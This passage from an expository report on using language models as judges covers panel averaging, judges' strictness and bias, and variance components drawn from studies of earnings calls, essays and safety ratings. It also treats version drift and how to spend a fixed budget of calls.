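| Average amount above human scores | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

The three runs nearly always gave identical scores, so averaging them could hardly change the results. Averaging the two judges' scores might not have helped much either. If their standardized scores correlated at .50, the average would correlate with human ratings at about .36, barely above Qwen's .34. Even if the judges' scores were uncorrelated, that correlation would reach only .43.

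The average correlation between two people's ratings was .97, which is very high for open-ended answers, perhaps because GPT-2's replies were often plainly good or plainly bad. Inconsistent human ratings are therefore unlikely to explain the judges' poor results. But Tiwari studied answer quality and used weak judges, so we can infer little from the correlations about how a current model would rate warmth. The rubric and the judges' highly repeatable scores would have reassured a builder who had no human ratings.

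### The reply for panels

Supporters of panels can still prefer three judges to one, because a builder without human ratings doesn't know which judge is best. Kohli's results show that a panel can beat the average judge even when it doesn't beat the best one, so a panel partly protects the builder against choosing a poor judge.

Panels also reduce dependence on a single vendor. If an update makes one of three judges 9 points more lenient, the average rises by only 3 points, and the builder can identify which judge changed by comparing its scores with those of the other two. If a judge favors its own vendor's chatbots, the builder can leave that judge out when rating those chatbots, as Contreras did.

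Such exclusions can create a new bias, however. Suppose Claude is 6 points stricter than the other two judges. Including Claude then lowers most chatbots' average scores by 2 points. Claude doesn't rate Anthropic's chatbots, so their scores will be 2 points too high by comparison. The builder can prevent this by adjusting for each judge's severity, as described earlier.

Disagreement within a panel also shows which texts need a human reader. When Kohli's judges were unanimous on MNLI, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when at least one disagreed. If people can rate only some of the replies, the ones the judges disagree on are a good place to start, along with a random sample of unanimous ones to catch errors that every judge shares.

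Perhaps the best argument for using a panel to rate traits is that it can expose an unclear trait. In Contreras's study, the five traits fall in the same order whether we rank them by agreement between judges or by the judges' agreement with people on individual replies. Five traits are too few to establish a rule, but the low correlation of .32 between judges on deference was a useful warning that the trait might be unclear. A builder who sees a correlation that low should read the replies on which the judges disagree most and decide what the question is supposed to mean before paying anyone to rate the rest.

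## What to average over

Someone building a scorer can use extra model calls to add another judge, another wording of the prompt, another run or another text to score. The best choice depends on how much the scores vary across each of these.

Generalizability theory, described earlier, separates the sources of variation in scores, and several studies have applied it to language models. The scores in these studies were for business calls, student essays and the safety of chatbot replies, not personality, so we can only infer how the findings apply to warmth.

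### Seven models scoring the same earnings calls

The largest set of figures comes from *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026). Seven models, each from a different developer, scored company managers' answers to analysts' questions in 1,946 earnings calls. Every model scored the answers on 13 measures using the same prompts, each with a definition and a numerical scale.

On average across the 13 measures, differences between calls accounted for 34.4% of the variance in scores, differences in the models' overall strictness for 33.4%, and the residual for 32.2%. Each model scored each call only once, so the residual combines disagreements about particular calls with any noise between runs.

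The table gives the shares for six measures and the reliability of the seven-model average. The last column, calculated from the shares, gives the number of models a builder must average to reach a reliability of .80 for ranking.

| Measure | Calls | Models | Residual | Reliability: ranking | Reliability: levels | Models needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 74% | 10% | 16% | .97 | .95 | 1 |
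| Innovation | 52% | 25% | 23% | .94 | .88 | 2 |
| Teamwork | 30% | 36% | 34% | .86 | .75 | 5 |
| Respect | 21% | 46% | 33% | .81 | .65 | 7 |
| Integrity | 13% | 59% | 28% | .76 | .51 | 9 |
| Specificity ratio | 4% | 68% | 28% | .49 | .22 | 29 |

Across the 13 measures, the seven-model average had a mean reliability of .84 for ranking and .72 for levels. The measures closest to personality traits are three dimensions of corporate culture: teamwork, respect and integrity. If warmth scores vary across models as respect scores do, one model would rank texts with a reliability of only .38, and the builder would need 16 models to reach a reliability of .80 for levels. Correcting each model's average against a sample of human ratings would cost much less. Boustanifar and Mansouri collected no human ratings, so their figures measure how well scores would generalize to other models, not how accurate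 they are.

### Why some measures do better

Models seem to agree more about concrete qualities than abstract ones. Most readers agree on what positive language is, and the words that convey it are easy to find, but "integrity" is more open to interpretation. The shares also depend on how much the calls differ, so the result for integrity may be poor partly because managers' answers vary little in it.

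Models can score the same evidence differently, as they did for political risk. In one call, Best Buy's managers discussed import tariffs. OpenAI's model scored the call .75 for political risk and cited that discussion. Alibaba's Qwen also mentioned the tariffs but scored the call 0. Defining whether tariffs count as political risk would have helped more than running either model again. Judges scoring warmth could similarly differ on whether apologies count.

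However, an exact rule doesn't guarantee that models will agree. For the specificity ratio, the models had to count names, dates, sums of money and other specific items, then divide by the number of words. This was the most explicit of the 13 measures and the least reliable. The median count of specific items ranged from 12 for one model to 100 for another, and the models' word counts ranged from about a tenth of the true number to more than twice it. Substituting the true word counts raised the average correlation between models from .23 to .47.

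Asking the models simply to rate how specific the answers were worked better than the rule, and their scores correlated at .54. An anchor should therefore describe something a reader can recognize, such as "offers to help with the next step". If a rubric needs a count, it should come from software.

Boustanifar and Mansouri asked each model how confident it was in each score, but the answers were little use for deciding when to save calls by skipping the extra judges. About 30% of all scores came with a confidence of exactly .80. Keeping only the calls on which both models in a pair were at or above their usual confidence lowered the average correlation from .52 to .48.

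### People and models scoring the same essays

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) measures the variation among human and model raters. Thirty American college students learning Chinese each wrote two stories and two replies to emails. Two trained human raters and seven models, from GPT-3.5 to o1, scored every text on a scale of 0 to 6. The table gives the variance components.

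| Source of variation | Stories: people | Stories: models | Emails: people | Emails: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | .286 | .345 | .504 | .345 |
| Tasks | .090 | .037 | .103 | .000 |
| Raters | .091 | .036 | .096 | .000 |
| Students by tasks | .093 | .130 | .297 | .433 |
| Students by raters | .059 | .094 | .054 | .021 |
| Tasks by raters | .000 | .070 | .004 | .188 |
| Residual | .068 | .311 | .088 | .396 |

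(For the models' task component on stories, the study's text gives .013 instead of .037.)

People and models differ most in the residual, which contains disagreements about individual texts as well as noise. The residual was more than four times as large for the models. As a result, one model's score for one story had a reliability of .392, compared with .566 for one person's. For emails, the reliability was .289 for a model and .535 for a person. The exact values are uncertain because there were only 30 students and some of the models are now old.

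These components also apply to comparing chatbots, with each student as a chatbot and each task as a user's message. "Students by tasks" then measures how much a chatbot's standing depends on the message, and "students by raters" measures how much it depends on the judge. For emails, "students by tasks" was large and "students by raters" was small, so adding a second email improves reliability more than adding a second judge. One model scoring two emails per student would have a reliability of .44, compared with .35 for two models scoring one email. For stories, the two options are nearly equal (.52 and .51).

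Sunkavalli's 2026 audit covers newer models and measures the noise between runs separately. Twelve judges each scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Differences between essays, including their topics, accounted for 60% of the variance. Another 17% came from some judges being stricter than others, 15% from judges disagreeing about particular essays or topics, and 8% from differences between repeated runs.

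One judge scoring each essay once would therefore rank the essays with a reliability of .72. Averaging three runs from that judge would raise the reliability to .77, and averaging single runs from three judges would raise it to .89. Adding judges may help more with a more varied panel, because five of the twelve judges were versions of Claude Sonnet or Opus.

The two essay studies differ on whether models vary more in strictness than people do. Sunkavalli also had model judges score English essays that two trained raters had marked. The raters' averages differed by about 1% of the scale, and the spread in strictness among the judges was 8 to 15 times the spread implied by the two raters. Song and colleagues found more variation in overall strictness between their two raters than among the models. Their models were strict on some tasks and lenient on others, especially the emails. Each study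 had only two human raters, so neither is much evidence about human raters in general.

Raters may differ more in strictness when a task needs more interpretation. *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and Zhai, 2025) studied teachers who watched classroom videos, then wrote about the students' ideas and how the teacher in the video responded to them. GPT-4, a trained classifier and three people marked whether each answer showed the relevant knowledge. The variance in strictness among these raters was 0.249 for answers about students' ideas and 6.343 for answers about the teacher's response, which needed more interpretation.

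Those variances are in squared log-odds. If an average rater would pass an answer half the time, a rater one standard deviation more lenient would pass it 62% of the time in the first task and 93% in the second. GPT-4 was the most lenient rater and the classifier the strictest, so much of the variance may come from mixing human and machine raters. Rating warmth is probably more like the second task than the first, which is another reason to distrust uncorrected levels.

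### Wordings, temperatures and runs

The calls and essays provide little evidence about the wording of the prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) varied the wording, the judge, the number of runs and the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. In the main test of judges, three models decided whether 141 chatbot replies were safe.

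Messing calculated how much each source contributed to the uncertainty in the average safety score:

| Source | Share of the variance in the average |
|---|---|
| Judges' overall strictness | 43.8% |
| Differences between replies within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular replies | 16.7% |
| Wordings affecting judges differently | 12.4% |
| Every other source | Under 5% each |

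These shares describe an average, so they aren't comparable with those from the calls and essays, which describe single scores. Averaging had already reduced some sources far more than others. The noise between runs was large for a single reply but contributed less than 0.5% to the average, because the design included thousands of ratings.

The wording's overall effect was also below 0.5%, but the 12.4% means that a change in wording raised some judges' scores more than others'. A builder who tests several wordings on one judge therefore can't assume that the results will hold for another judge.

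Messing recommends running a small pilot in which every judge rates the same texts with every wording, then using the results to design the main study. For the safety replies, the suggested design used three judges and three wordings with no repeated runs. It cut the standard error by 49% compared with one judge and one wording, at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and eight runs cut it by only another 5% and cost 120 times as much as the simplest design.

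Averaging over judges and wordings also improved agreement with people. On 4,676 pairs of chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena, a single judge scoring each answer separately favored the human voter's choice 67.0% of the time. Averaging over three judges and five wordings raised this to 72.5%. For pairwise comparisons, the gain was smaller, from 68.3% to 69.6%.

A pilot is useful only if all the wordings ask for the same thing. Messing tried five prompts for a multiple-choice test. One omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the replies to that prompt were cut off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to the prompt from 2.7% to 70%. A bare-name prompt and an anchored rubric also measure somewhat different things, so a builder should compare them before deciding whether to average them.

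Sunkavalli found more evidence that wording can matter. Paraphrasing the Portuguese rubric left the judges in nearly the same order of strictness (rank correlation .89), but paraphrasing the English one changed the order more (.56). Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones made some judges stricter and others more lenient.

Repeated runs seem to be the least worthwhile thing to average over in these studies. In Sunkavalli's study, the temperature setting of 0.7 accounted for between 38% and 100% of the noise between runs, depending on the judge, yet lowering it to zero moved no judge's average by more than 9 points out of 1,000. A builder can therefore reduce the noise without adding runs, either by lowering the temperature or by using the expected score.

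Averaging can remove only some of the error in models' ratings. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, models rated teaching from lesson transcripts, and the choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error in predicting how much students learned. Learning is harder to predict than observers' ratings of a text, but the models also shared much of their error.

### When a judge changes version

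Scores can also change when a developer updates a model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judges on the same 977 essays. In the table, a positive shift means the newer model gave higher scores. Weighted kappa, unlike the correlation, falls when scores are consistently too high or too low.

| Change of judge | Shift in average score (out of 1,000) | Correlation with human scores | Weighted kappa |
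|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | .51 to .51 | .32 to .36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | .51 to .53 | .36 to .25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | .55 to .56 | .36 to .35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | .47 to .50 | .18 to .33 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | .50 to .53 | .38 to .38 |

Correlations hardly changed, so a builder who monitored only correlations would have missed the shifts in scores. Sonnet 4.6 ranked the essays slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 but scored them 133 points lower. Scores shifted in both directions within the Sonnet family, so earlier updates don't predict how the next one will change them.

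Sunkavalli predicted that updates would change strictness but not weighted kappa, and reports that this prediction failed. The prediction was in a plan written before data collection, although nobody outside the project can confirm the plan's date.

To detect a shift, the builder can keep a fixed set of texts and have both versions score them. Twenty essays gave at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts, but detecting the 19-point shift took about 100. Correcting each version against 100 human-scored essays removed the 133-point shift on average, though a single correction was typically off by about 7 points. The old version may not stay available for long, however. Sonnet 4's provider blocked Sunkavalli's access partway through the study.

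Newer models may also agree with each other more than older ones do. Boustanifar and Mansouri rescored 250 calls with 2026 models from OpenAI and Google. The correlation between the two developers' models rose from .37 to .61 for the specificity ratio, from .68 to .73 for how clearly managers answered, and from .91 to .92 for sentiment. Components estimated on last year's judges may therefore overstate how many judges a builder needs now.

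### Spending 600 calls on two chatbots

Suppose a builder has 600 calls to find out which of two chatbots is warmer. Both chatbots answer the same messages, and the same judge scores both replies to a message with the same prompt. A strict judge then lowers both chatbots' scores equally, and a message that invites warmth raises both. Three sources of error remain in the difference between the chatbots' averages: the choice of messages, judges who favor one chatbot, and the residual. With 300 ratings per chatbot, the standard error of the difference is

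SE = √[2(v_message / n + v_judge / J + v_residual / 300)],

where n is the number of messages and J is the number of judges.

Song and colleagues' variance components for models can be used as the three variances. "Students by tasks" becomes v_message, "students by raters" becomes v_judge, and the residual stays the same. These values are only illustrative, because they come from scores of students' Chinese, not chatbots' warmth. For the design with three runs, the calculation counts 35% of the residual as noise between runs, as in Sunkavalli's data. The table gives the standard errors in points on a scale from 0 to 6.

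| Use of 600 calls | SE with email components | SE with story components |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, 100 messages, three runs | .24 | .44 |
| One judge, 300 messages | .22 | .44 |
| Three judges, the same 100 messages | .16 | .26 |
| Three judges, 100 different messages each | .14 | .26 |
| Six judges, 50 different messages each | .11 | .19 |

With either set of components, the standard error is lowest when six judges each score 50 messages and highest when calls are used for repeated runs. Using six judges instead of one cuts the standard error by at least half, with no extra calls.

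The one-judge design also understates its own error. With the email components, the standard error calculated from the spread of that judge's 300 differences would be about .07, a third of the true figure. Collecting more messages would widen the gap. Messing found the same problem on Chatbot Arena, where nominal 95% intervals from one judge and one wording contained the panel's average only 78% of the time once there were 2,000 matches.

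The advice would change if the judges had little bias toward particular chatbots. With v_judge at zero, one judge and 300 messages would do as well as any panel. The builder can check this with a pilot in which all six judges score both chatbots' replies to the same ten messages, which takes 120 calls. If the difference between the chatbots is nearly the same for every judge, the rest of the budget can go to the judge that agrees best with people. Otherwise, the remaining 480 calls cover 240 new messages, 40 per judge. Even if the builder discarded the pilot scores, the standard errors would be only .12 and .19.

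None of the studies gives a variance component for the effect of wording on the gap between two chatbots. But varying the wording requires no extra judgments here, so each judge can use one wording for 20 of its messages and a second for the other 20.

The builder should also have each judge score the two replies to a message one after the other, instead of scoring all of one chatbot's replies first. Suppose a developer replaced one of the six judges with a new version after it had scored the first chatbot but before it scored the second, and the new version was stricter by as much as Sonnet 4.6 was. That judge's scores would drop by 0.8 points on this scale, and the difference between the chatbots would shift by 0.13, which is more than the standard error of 0.11. The 20 replies from the pilot can serve as the fixed set for detecting such an update, which takes 20 calls for each judge that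 changed.
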